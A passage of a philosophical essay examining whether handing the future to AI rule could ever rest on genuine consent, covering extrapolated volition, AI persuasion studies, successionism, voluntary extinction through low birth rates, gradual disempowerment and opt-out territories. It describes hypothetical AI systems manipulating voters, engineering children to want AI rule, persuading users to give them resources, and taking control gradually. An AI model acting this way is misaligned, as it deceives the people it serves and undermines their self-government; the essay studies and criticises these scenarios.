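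Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI would first work out what kind of AI people would want, if any, and might then rewrite itself or shut down. He hoped it would give humanity time to grow up and then decide matters by direct vote. Unless people could insist on that vote, the arrangement would still hand the future to AI.

There are many ways to improve a person, and whoever chose the method could also be choosing the person's answer. The Slovenian beekeeper has already heard the case for a handover, so more facts might not change her mind. If she could think for a thousand years, she might come to find elections trivial, but she might also lose interest in bees, her family and everything else that made her who she was. Making her more like the person she wishes to be could remove her stubbornness or strengthen her independence, depending on what she disliked about herself at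 the time.

Yudkowsky saw that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each best by its own standards. He was willing to accept this as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable when judging whether the outcome is good, but it doesn't settle who may choose the definition. He admitted as much when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

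The idealized majority might also treat the minority badly. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. This might prevent a disaster, but it would give one person a veto over everyone's future.

Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to what idealized versions of ourselves would want. He argues that you have a reason to pursue whatever you would care about after more reflection, just as you have a reason to refuse a drink that you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. If there are no objective moral truths, he would like AI to follow a compromise among the moral theories that humans would reach after reflection. He imagines, for example, that half of them would want the greatest total well-being,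 30 percent would care about benefits to particular people, and 20 percent would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of happiness. A different method of reflection could produce different shares and therefore a different future.

The poisoned drink example is persuasive because you would agree at once if someone told you about the poison. Yudkowsky similarly argued that, in dealings between people, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are poor at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere. He thought AI called for different precautions, but he also wrote that his proposed system would have "no moral authority" and that people who disagreed with it would not have to change their minds.

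### When actual people refuse

In 1979 Georgette Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse refusing blood under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, gave her a transfusion anyway and probably saved her life. The courts later ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery. He could have relied on what she would have wanted if there had been no card, but because she had refused in writing, he couldn't appeal to what she would have chosen if better informed.

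Refusals of a handover should count in the same way. A hypothetical agreement might help a guardian decide for a small child, who can't give a competent answer. It can't turn the beekeeper's refusal into consent, whether the people who supposedly agreed are behind a veil of ignorance or are wiser versions of herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes an attempt to make hypothetical agreement binding by treating the people behind the veil as trustees for those they represent, but the beekeeper never appointed them.

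Rawls thought just institutions give citizens equal political liberties, such as the right to vote and stand for office. Permanent AI rule would take these away from everybody. He allowed people to limit a basic liberty only to protect liberty itself, so more wealth or longer lives wouldn't justify the loss. Rawls also thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, including people who never consented to them. A follower of his might argue that people would therefore have to obey a just AI government whether or not they agreed to it, but permanent AI rule wouldn't be just by Rawls's standards, so this duty wouldn't apply.

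Extreme danger could make a refusal unreasonable. If everyone would certainly die without a handover, Scanlon's test might permit one over the beekeeper's objection, since other people could object more strongly to being left to die. But the handover would override her claim, and she would still not have authorized the AI to rule her.

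## Consent shaped by AI persuasion or by design

If an AI could change the Slovenian beekeeper's mind, nobody would need to overrule her. Suppose it talks with her every evening for a month, and she then votes for a handover. Her agreement is actual rather than hypothetical, but the AI that persuaded her gains power from her vote. Whether she has authorized it to rule her depends on how it persuaded her.

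### Agreement that power produces for itself

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's "critical theory principle", which holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced it. A state that indoctrinates its subjects therefore still dominates them. Its justification is circular, since they believe it only because of the state's own power.

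According to Williams, if someone learns that she accepts a moral claim only because somebody's power made her accept it, she no longer has any reason to believe it. As a test of consent this is too lenient, since power is rarely the only reason people believe something. A more useful test is whether people would have refused without the influence of those who stand to gain and, if so, whether they would still agree after learning exactly how that influence worked.

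When someone gives property to a person who has strong influence over them, English courts can require the recipient to show that the giver decided freely. In the 1870s, a Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood and gave most of her property to its mother superior. The rules forbade sisters to ask outsiders for advice without permission. After leaving, she sued to get back what remained, and in 1887 the Court of Appeal held that the gift had been open to challenge because she had made it without independent advice. She still lost because she had waited about six years to sue. Under the same rule, an AI or its developer would have to show that people had agreed freely to a handover, so the public would not have to prove manipulation that it might be unable to detect.

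Aytac thinks Williams's principle rules out too much. Some people accept a state because its power over others is part of their identity, and he denies that the state dominates them. For example, citizens of the country that built the ruling AI might support it out of national pride, without it ever having threatened or deceived them. His point seems fair for those citizens, but their pride would not give the AI authority over foreigners.

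### How people might come to say yes

An AI can benefit from someone's consent without making it invalid, just as a surgeon can earn money from an operation they recommend and still have the patient's valid consent. Suppose an AI argues that it should govern by showing a nurse thirty years of hospital records that outside researchers have checked, and she agrees. She would not have agreed without that argument, but learning how the AI persuaded her would give her no reason to change her mind.

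Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI would be manipulating a widower if it falsely told him that a minister's mistake had killed his wife. It could also manipulate him without lying, by waiting for the anniversary of her death and then telling him about every fatal error by human officials and none by machines. He would probably be furious if he found out, so his agreement would fail the test.

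Adaptive preferences are harder to judge, because there may be no manipulator. A person has an adaptive preference when limited options or pressure have led her to want what she already has. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to want something else, as when an injured runner takes up chess. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum gave the more serious example of badly undernourished women in a desert area of southern India who had not considered their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to expect more.

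A translator who has lost her work to AI and has heard for ten years that AI rule is inevitable might likewise stop caring about having a say, even though nobody has lied to her. If she would want a say again once she believed people could keep one, her agreement mostly reflects what she thinks is possible. The same may be true of the developer who told Teslo that there was no alternative.

Serene Khader warned in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that people who have adapted to bad options can't decide for themselves, since many are making a sensible trade among those options. The translator may still value self-government but value her son's treatment more. Offering her other ways to get the treatment and asking again would be better than declaring her incompetent.

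Dependence can undermine consent even when people see their situation clearly. A city might rely on AI to run its water, hospitals and food supply for forty years, until nobody remembers how to do it. If voters must then choose between permanent AI rule and losing these services, they will sensibly choose AI rule. They understand exactly why they are agreeing, but they have no real alternative. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, so this could happen without any AI seeking power. One way to find out whether people have a choice is to ask what would happen to them immediately after a no vote.

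Designed preferences are the most extreme case. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a cow-like animal comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. It was bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. Arthur Dent is appalled, but another guest thinks this is better than eating an animal that objects.

A handover could work the same way. Suppose an AI selects embryos and plans their education so that the children grow up finding self-government tedious. At 18, nearly all of them vote to keep the AI in charge. They know how they came to feel this way and don't mind, so they too pass the test. But the AI also chose the standards by which they judge what it did to them, so their vote can't authorize its rule, any more than the animal's enthusiasm can show that breeding it was acceptable.

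Someone could object that nobody chooses her own earliest wishes, and that parents also bring up children to share their values. But parents have far less control over the result than a designer would, and they seldom do it to get the child's permission for something. Still, designed wishes are real. When Arthur, in Douglas Adams's novel, orders a salad instead of eating an animal bred to want to be eaten, he does nothing for the animal. Similarly, if children raised to be content under AI rule would be miserable running a government, that is a reason not to force them to, even though their contentment gives the AI no right to rule.

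The same reasoning applies to AI systems. If developers build one to enjoy serving people, its enjoyment is poor evidence that it has agreed to serve. If they build millions to want AI rule, the votes of those systems would also be poor evidence of consent, and would raise the problem of numbers as well.

### What chatbots can talk people into

AI can already change people's minds in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The average chatbot setup moved them 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model,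 training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they started out opposed.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Giving people many facts worked better. In the most persuasive setups, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

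*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

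| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

After talking to the AI, 48 percent of people who had opposed its position supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser increased them by 7 pence.

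None of this shows that the AI manipulated anyone, because giving people facts is normally a good way to persuade them. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying. The AI averaged roughly 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, too many for a voter to check them all.

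In Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and found no consistent advantage for the truth. So if people came to favour a handover after talking to an AI, their support would be weak evidence that a handover was a good idea.

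### One point or twenty-one

Outside such experiments, people can close the chat window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world,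 although any campaign could use it.

Suppose 40 percent of voters favour a handover. A shift of 1 point would leave support well short of a majority, while a shift of 21 would raise it to 61 percent. The larger shift would require nearly everyone to have the conversation shortly before voting. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift shrank by the same proportion, only about 3 points would remain.

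This is less reassuring for a permanent handover than for most policies, because a change of heart ten months later would come too late.

The small effect of covert argument may not generalize to a handover either. An economic policy probably comes up rarely in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, whereas people would talk about a handover constantly in the months before a vote. Their views on it may also be less settled. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports research in which the largest shift concerned a state ballot measure, not a candidate, and a handover referendum would resemble a ballot measure. But people might be much less willing to give up self-government than an opinion about taxes.

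These experiments also used chatbots that argued because researchers told them to. They didn't test an AI that sought power for itself, one far more capable than today's, or one that had been a voter's doctor and confidant for twenty years. They show that a vote on a handover would need protection from AI persuasion, but we can't determine from them how much would be enough.

### Why successionism might spread

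People may also persuade themselves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit offers a hypothesis about why some people come to welcome AI replacing humanity, a view he calls successionism. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Kulveit thinks ideas spread partly because they relieve such tensions, whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves them very well because it presents a possible catastrophe as progress and the people causing it as heroes.

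He adds that chatbots can now spread ideas too, and that some have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

Kulveit illustrates his hypothesis with quotations but doesn't measure how such beliefs spread. He expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be most common among them. But the same pattern would appear if the people who understood AI best had found good reasons for successionism.

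Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in successionism, that would not make it false. He accepts this and sets out his objections to successionism separately. One reader of his essay complained that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same piece about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom.

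The hypothesis is more useful as a warning about consent. If developers accept a handover because it makes them more comfortable with their work, they should be cautious about treating their enthusiasm as evidence of what everyone else would want.

### Persuasion against a handover

Politicians, officials and company executives might lose their positions under AI rule, so they would have reason to frighten people away from it. Developers also influence what chatbots say about AI rule. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to respect human oversight, so people can't treat Claude's answer on whether AI should govern as independent of the company.

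By Williams's reasoning, a belief that human governments deserve to rule doesn't count in their favour if those governments produced the belief. But people who refuse to hand power to an AI because of that belief still haven't consented. Similarly, a patient who turns down surgery because of a false rumour hasn't agreed to it, although whoever spread the rumour has wronged her. If manipulated refusals counted as agreement, an AI could dismiss anyone who opposed it as a victim of propaganda.

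Persuasion by AI on both sides might not cancel out. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but showed no sign of increasing it. A public that heard from AI on both sides could become less sure of its views, which would be a reason to put off the decision.

### Protecting the decision

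Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues. When people first read that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions, its effect was at least two points smaller on every issue. A simple label made little difference. But Herweg found that a chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Everyone would already know that an AI stood to gain from a handover, so stating its interest might not protect them much. A very advanced AI might also have aims that its written instructions didn't reveal.

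Another approach is to restrict how AI argues. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that later corrections could undo the damage. In Hackenburg and Wagner's experiments, an AI that wrote as briefly and slowly as a debater was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Even an AI limited this way would be like a champion debater meeting privately with every voter, and somebody would have to enforce the limits on a system that might be good at evading them.

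Independent advice would have helped Miss Allcard, but it may be hard to find for a decision about AI rule. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) raises the concern that a single chatbot voice could manufacture consensus, and explores giving users several. But several voices from one company would still have the same owner, and rival companies might all profit from AI rule. Human advisers would have different interests but might not understand the technology well enough to advise on it.

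Persuasion fades, so a year between the end of campaigning and the vote would remove much of the effect of a single conversation, provided that the AI didn't start another one. The wait would also delay any cures.

People could also discuss the question without any AI present. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone chatted with a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Discussion among humans might therefore keep people in the habit of arguing back.

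Keeping AI out of the room would also deprive them of help that many people in CIP's survey wanted in understanding a difficult subject. They could make worse mistakes without it, and a confident neighbour can mislead people too. AI would still influence the discussion, because people who had talked to it since childhood would bring many of its arguments with them.

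## Human extinction as the sum of individual choices

If there were never a vote, nobody would need to win over the public, honestly or otherwise. Over the next few centuries, couples might freely choose to have one child or none, in most cases, while businesses, ministries and households freely gave more of their work to AI. Eventually humanity could die out, or live on without running anything, even though nobody had been forced. Nobody would have asked humanity's permission either, because no single choice seemed to need it.

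If this is possible, a future without humans or human control might come about legitimately even though no one had the right to choose it for everyone else.

### Volunteers and artificial children

Some people already want humanity to end through individual choices. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover. Knight (1991) predicted in the movement's newsletter, *These Exit Times*, that life on Earth would improve as more people made this choice. Participation is voluntary, and the movement doesn't propose anything to take humanity's place.

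The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), does propose a successor. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with everything that matters morally about human ones, including consciousness, while leaving out faults such as cruelty and ageing. He then appeals to the common belief that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves if future generations lose far more, even if our choice changes who they will be. Shiller sees no good way to accept this but deny that we should greatly improve their lives when we would give up comparatively little. He argues that artificial creatures could live better than humans and use fewer resources. He concludes that once we can create them, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave them the resources.

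Shiller rules out both suicide and imposing extinction on living people against their wishes, though his word "engineer" suggests force. He imagines people having artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. He wouldn't bar anyone from having human children, and thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to each person. He would even accept keeping a few small human communities for diversity.

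These limits remove most of the objections about consent, but they also make extinction unlikely. If people who want human children may have them, some will. Shiller says replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do "as a species", but couples decide whether to have children, and nearly all of them would have to agree with him for humans to die out.

### How small families add up

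Low birth rates could take humanity a long way toward extinction without anyone intending it. A population usually replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children on average. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) explains that about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need to have about 205 babies to have 100 daughters. The replacement figure is slightly higher than that because some of those daughters will die before they can have children.

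If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.71, times the size of the last. Eight billion people become 5.7 billion after one generation, 4.1 billion after two and about 1.1 billion after six, which is 180 years at 30 years per generation. A real population would take longer to start shrinking, because it includes many young people who haven't had children yet.

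| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population after six generations, starting from 8 billion | Generations until fewer than 10,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 3.2 billion | 89 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.1 billion | 41 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 93 million | 19 |

*After the Spike* (2025, excerpted in Literary Hub), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, reports that two-thirds of people live in countries where birth rates are too low to sustain the population. If the whole world averaged 1.6 children per woman, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within 300 years. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion would follow. The book also lists 26 countries where the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has dropped below 1.9 since 1950, and it has not returned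 to replacement level in any of them.

Estimates of the current world fertility rate differ. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put it at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, while *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts it a little above 2. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement. They put the global replacement rate closer to 2.2, because more children die in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

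Population projections beyond 2100 vary widely. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections by Samir KC, a researcher at the Austrian institute. His central scenario has about 4.2 billion people in 2300, and the others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

None of this is a forecast of extinction. At 1.5 children per woman, it would take 41 generations, or more than 1,200 years, for the population to fall below 10,000. Spears and Geruso think something would interrupt the decline before it reached the last couple. A catastrophe that a larger population would have survived might wipe out a small one, or a collapse in living standards might push birth rates back up.

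Groups that like large families could also reverse the decline. Suppose 1 percent of people belong to a community whose women average three children, everyone else averages 1.5, and all children follow their parents' example. After seven generations, the community would outnumber everyone else by about 970 million to 750 million, and the world's population would soon be growing again. But if half the community's children left in each generation and had small families, the community would shrink just as fast as the rest of humanity.

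Humanity would die out purely by choice only if practically everyone chose small families or none for many generations. A single community that had enough children and kept them as members could prevent it. Leaving the decision to individuals protects dissenters better than a referendum would, because people who have no children don't stop their neighbours from having them.

### If every step is just

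In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave the best-known argument that free choices make their results just: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and the fans can hardly complain, because they chose to pay him. By the same reasoning, if each couple may decide not to have children and each firm may decide to use AI, nobody can complain about the result.

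One reply is that people often make such choices under pressure. The owner of a small accountancy firm might prefer human staff but expect to lose her clients to rivals that use AI. Nozick would still call her choice voluntary. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable couple marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought their marriage was voluntary because the others had a right to choose as they did. The accountant's rivals likewise have a right to decide whether to hire people.

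Even if each person chooses voluntarily, she may not want what everyone's choices produce together. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, each owner gains 5 points by handing her firm's decisions to AI, but each handover also costs every owner, including her, 0.1 points in lost influence over the economy. An owner is therefore 4.9 points better off handing over than not, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do so, each gains 5 points and loses 10, so they would all have preferred that nobody did it, even though each owner chose sensibly.

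It may also be impossible to tell whether a single step is just or unjust without considering the others. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. He thought each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does great harm. A defender of Nozick could agree and deny that pressing the button was ever a just step. But then anyone defending gradual AI rule has to look at where the steps lead before calling them just.

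People who choose differently can lose out as well. Nozick said that those who didn't pay Chamberlain still had what they had before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 that what people can do with their share depends on what others have. A couple with three children in an emptying valley may keep their house and savings but lose the school, the midwife and anyone for the children to marry. This is a hardship, although it's doubtful that their neighbours owed it to them to have more children.

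They would have a much stronger complaint if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues consider this one way people could become unable to meet basic needs in a rich economy. It would be wrong even under Nozick's theory. He held that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the others dried up later.

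What people choose also differs from what their choices bring about. *After the Spike* describes Preeti, a woman in northern India who had her first baby in 2022. She expected to have one more child, hoped for a boy, and planned to be sterilised after that. Her decision was about her family. Spears and Geruso add that a visitor to a playground could not tell whether the town's families were large enough to keep its population stable. A member of Knight's movement who has no children is choosing extinction, as far as one person can, but most people with small families are not. Low birth rates therefore can't count as humanity's consent to die out.

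This matters only if dying out would need anyone's consent. Young people who leave a mountain village for the city may cause it to disappear without wronging anybody. Extinction might be similar on a larger scale, unless people owe it to someone to have children.

### Whether anyone must have children

The British philosopher James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, because it will do so eventually and some generation will have to be the last. He recognises that people want successors, partly so that they can leave behind something they value. But he thinks other reasons can outweigh this wish, especially when the children would be likely to suffer greatly.

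An obvious objection to Lenman's position is that everyone also dies eventually, yet people care a great deal whether they die at 30 or 90. This objection is weaker than it might seem, because someone who dies at 30 loses sixty years, while people who are never born lose nothing, at least on the views that Narveson and Finneron-Burns defend. Only the people who live through an early extinction would suffer from it.

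The last people alive could suffer badly. If all births stopped tomorrow, in seventy years the youngest person on Earth would be about 70, with no younger nurses, farmers or electricians. A slow decline would be much easier, since there would always be some young people. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about half the size of its grandparents' generation, which would strain pensions and hospitals but needn't leave anyone abandoned.

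Shiller answers that the last humans need not feel lonely or desperate, because they would have one another and their artificial children. His argument depends on this, since he supports replacement only if living people can go through it in relative comfort. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such children could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own. That prospect might not comfort people who wanted human grandchildren.

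If the last people were all over 80 and relied on machines for food and medicine, their agreement to AI rule would be worth little, for the same reason as in the city that could no longer run its own water supply and hospitals.

Gheaus argued in "Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?" (2015) that hardship of this kind for the last generation might be serious enough to give people a duty to have children. In *Why Have Children?* (2012), the Canadian philosopher Christine Overall defends a strong right not to reproduce and denies that avoiding extinction would oblige women to give birth. Pregnancy uses a woman's body for nine months and can injure or kill her, so a duty to have children would demand far more than a duty to pay tax.

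Overall's view seems right about individual women. Going from 1.5 children per woman to 2.1 would take six more children for every ten women, but we can't infer from this which of them should have one. Gheaus's argument is more convincing when applied to society as a whole, and it fits her view that adults owe today's children the means to raise families of their own. Adults could meet such a duty without becoming parents, for instance by paying for nurseries.

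That may not be enough to raise birth rates. Aris reports that Singapore set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the worldwide decline, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They suspect the cause is modern life itself, which makes "a third child expensive and childlessness cheap".

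Coercion has a worse record. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and its fertility rate nearly doubled the next year, to about 3.7 children per woman. By the mid-1980s most of that increase had disappeared, and thousands of women had died from unsafe abortions. Geruso and Spears say that coercive policies have typically wrecked people's lives, and that there is no clear evidence they changed fertility much in the long run.

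If no individual has a duty to have children, a truly voluntary extinction might need nobody's authorization, because it would consist only of people choosing not to have them. This argument doesn't extend to replacing humans with AI, because the successors Shiller describes would need land, minerals and power stations while humans were still alive, and people who objected would have a claim to a say in who got these resources.

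### Losing control without a decision

Giving tasks to AI could produce a handover much sooner than low birth rates could produce extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. They note that in the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Workers earn money and spend it, so businesses do well by making what workers want. The importance of this link is easy to overlook because no large economy has ever run without workers.

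The change could begin with a freight company that lets an AI plan its routes, then its hiring, then its investments. The AI does these jobs well, and rivals that use AI already charge less. Young people see less point in training as managers, even before AI can do the whole job, so fewer people could take the work back. As wages shrink, the government raises more of its money from AI profits and less from workers.

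As Ball warned, a government that needs its people less may listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to people they hardly need to tax. Ministers also start asking AI what the law means and what the next law should be.

Attempts to fix one part of this problem can make another part worse. For example, if a government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people could still buy what they wanted, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI entertainment would gain more power over what they could read and watch. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians.

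None of this requires a power-seeking AI, since each system could be doing just what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or defining event. A handover could therefore happen without anyone deciding on it, and voters would never have a proposal to reject.

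This outcome isn't certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because workers who lost their wages would stop buying things, which could leave companies with less money to spend on AI. Workers could also vote for restrictions while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that richer AI companies would resist those restrictions, and that AI systems might come to trade mostly with each other. Some governments would probably act in time, but they would then have to compete with those that didn't.

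The argument from voluntary steps is weaker for handing the future to AI than for childlessness. A couple who choose not to have children are giving up something of their own. The freight company was also free to let an AI plan its routes, but neither it nor its customers had any authority over the country's future to pass on.

Governments do have authority of that kind, but they hold it on behalf of other people. Locke wrote that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated it. Parliaments routinely let officials fill in the details of laws, and an AI could do the same work under their supervision. But a parliament that gradually let an AI write and interpret all its laws, until nobody else could, would give away power that belonged to its voters, even if no single step seemed important enough to ask them about.

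## Opt-outs, divided territory and handovers that can be undone

Handing the future to AI raises problems of consent largely because the handover covers everyone. If an AI could govern only those who agreed and leave those who refused under their existing governments, nobody would have to override a refusal. Refusals might also matter less if people kept part of the universe for themselves, or could take their authority back after ten years. But each of these designs depends on the AI keeping a promise to people far less capable than it is.

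### Living apart under human government

Nozick described a general version of the first design in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People could found any kind of community, from a monastery to a commune, as long as it kept its members' voluntary support. He distinguished three kinds of utopian. "Existential" utopians want their favourite community to exist for those who choose it, "missionary" utopians hope to persuade everyone to join, and "imperialistic" utopians would force everyone in. Only the last group has to reject his framework. A supporter of AI rule who would leave alone those who refuse it could accept the framework.

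Nozick also doubted that anyone could work out the best society just by thinking about it, and asked readers to imagine cavemen trying. He preferred to let people try different communities and leave the ones they disliked. By this reasoning, people would learn more about AI rule from ten AI-governed cities that anyone could enter or leave than from any argument about it.

*Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (Thousand Nations, 2009) points out that Nozick's model assumes leaving a community and founding a new one both cost nothing. In practice, people who refuse AI rule would need enough land and energy for a working economy, and protection against richer AI-run neighbours outbidding them for both. People under AI rule would want a guarantee in return that the refusers wouldn't build a rival superintelligence or engineer a plague. Checking this would require inspections, so the refusers'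 government would not be fully independent.

The framework is supposed to protect communities from imperialists. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that Nozick thought it might have no central authority, in which case communities would have to defend one another. That might work if they were about equally strong, but here the community they needed protection from would be stronger than all the others combined.

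Weaker peoples have relied on such guarantees before. In 1868, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux and agreed to take no land unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. The Sioux could at least appeal to a court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

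### When staying counts as consent

If people could leave AI rule, its supporters might say that those who stayed had consented to it. Locke said much the same about people who live in a country. Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, so that his staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

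How much evidence of consent staying provides therefore depends on the alternative. Staying under the AI would be some evidence of consent if a third of the world's farmland remained under human government and anyone could move there with her savings, but almost none if the only human territory were an Arctic island without a hospital. Even Nozick, who thought people could choose voluntarily among bad options, required that whoever narrowed the options had a right to do so. By that standard, staying would not be voluntary if supporters of AI rule had seized all the good land.

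It also matters who has to move. The beekeeper already lives in Slovenia, and telling her to leave if she dislikes AI rule assumes that the AI has a right to govern Slovenia. It would be fairer for the volunteers to move, or for the AI to govern them where they live, as a church governs its members. Roads and police would be difficult to run the second way.

Children have not chosen either side. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* observes that Nozick's communities could be highly illiberal, though a minimal state would protect the right to leave them. That right does little for someone whose upbringing has made her unable to live anywhere else. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which makes it harder for those children to leave the community later. A child in the human territory might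 die of a disease that the AI could cure across the border, while one raised by the AI might never learn to manage without it. At a minimum, both sides would have to let every young adult spend a year or two across the border, with enough money and training to stay there.

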